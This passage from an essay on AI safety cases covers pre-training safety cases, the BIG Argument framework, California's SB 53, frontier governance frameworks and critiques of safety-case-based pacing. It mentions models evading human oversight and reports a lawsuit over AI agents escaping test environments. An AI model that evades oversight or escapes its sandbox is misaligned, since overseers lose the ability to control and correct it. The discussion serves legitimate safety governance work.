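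But the older industries that Feakins and colleagues recommend as models also issue safety cases in stages, as under Defence Standard 00-55 and in British nuclear practice. This works when each version builds on the previous one. ONR let unresolved questions about the EPR's control systems pass to later stages but tied each question to a particular point in the project. On Ajax this continuity failed because officials were unsure who had to check the assumptions about the headset in the Part 2 safety case.

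A method from Feakins and colleagues' own university divides the argument too. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a safety case for the whole system, covering its life from development to decommissioning. The letters stand for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument has four linked parts:

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ethics | How developers balance safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness |
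| AI system | Hazards of the whole system in which the model works, and controls such as backups and human oversight |
| Purpose-specific model | Training data, test data and safety requirements for a model with one task |
| General-purpose model | Dangerous capabilities, guardrails and the results of tests and audits |

Habli is an author of both papers, so the objection is probably not to all division. In the BIG Argument, claims in one part can change another. One of its examples is a program that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors identify the danger that it will recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The safety argument then changes how the model learns, because the developers penalise that recommendation during training and record the connection in the safety case.

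The method has less influence over the training of a general-purpose model. Habli and colleagues define such a model as one built without considering the final system that will contain it, so there is no specific setting, such as an intensive care ward, from which to derive a penalty. For this part of the argument, they point mainly to evaluations, independent audits and attempts to break the safeguards, which normally require a trained model. Their approach can fairly easily cover the whole life of a hospital program, but developers of large language models have to work out for themselves what the early part of the safety case should contain.

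A separate pre-training case is also practical because companies build several products from one pre-trained model, much as aircraft manufacturers use one type of engine in several aircraft. Repeating the whole argument about the training data in each product's safety case would waste effort, and the copies might become inconsistent.

The objection is best read as a condition on how developers divide the work. A pre-training case is useful if it names the assumptions that later stages must check and if somebody is responsible for each one. Developers can record both in one hazard log kept for the model's whole life. Without these links to later stages, people could finish the pre-training case and then forget it.

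Feakins and colleagues also criticise Hilton and colleagues, whom they read as implying that arguments about an organisation and its training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues argue that the need for a safe organisation probably grows with capability. The Nimrod and Ajax cases support this argument, since in both somebody had identified the hazard and the organisation failed to act on it.

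### Legal duties and proposed limits on training

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the news site TensorFeed. A developer can work out from its plans, before training begins, whether a model will exceed that threshold. The law then requires the developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It does not require anyone to accept a safety case before training starts.

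OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California law and the European Union's AI Act, applies the company's risk procedures to models it has released. For the risk that a model evades human oversight, the procedures also cover some models used internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the European code of practice requires developers to reassess the report on a model every six months and revise it if post-training changes the model's abilities. Nuclear plants have similar reviews every ten years, which is a long time for a reactor, but six months may cover the whole commercial life of a model. The main question of timing that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) left for future research was also how to update a safety case after deployment.

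Courts may impose requirements on AI development before these laws do. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped from test environments, and asked the court to order safeguards. If the state wins, a judge could impose conditions on how the company tests models.

In Britain, AISI wants to help companies develop good practice that could later become technical standards, and says it is not trying to impose requirements. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have independent examiners work inside AI companies. The proposal compares them to the Pentagon staff who oversee weapons production in contractors' factories, and says outside researchers usually reach AI companies after something has gone wrong, "not while key decisions are being made". Such examiners could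 question a choice of data before pre-training if the rules gave them access early enough.

OpenAI also calls for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Under a proposal by the company's leaders, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass each agreed level of ability. One suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure it throughout pre-training, so a limit based on it could stop a run partway through, whereas a test of the finished model would come too late. The proposal doesn't yet specify the limit or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

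Some critics think safety cases are the wrong tool for controlling the pace of development. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, examines a scheme in which a company must halt development unless outside auditors are convinced a model is safe to deploy. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Others could also steal the company's research and use it before the company had deployed anything, or even built a dangerous model.

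Starting the argument before training would partly answer this objection, because the developer could set its stopping point well short of the danger, as with the score of 48. It would not address Westover's other main complaint, that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Developers have even less evidence before training than after it, so an auditor under pressure to approve a run would find it easy to accept a plausible plan. Westover prefers simple limits for now, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. Regulators could enforce such a rule without judging a safety argument.
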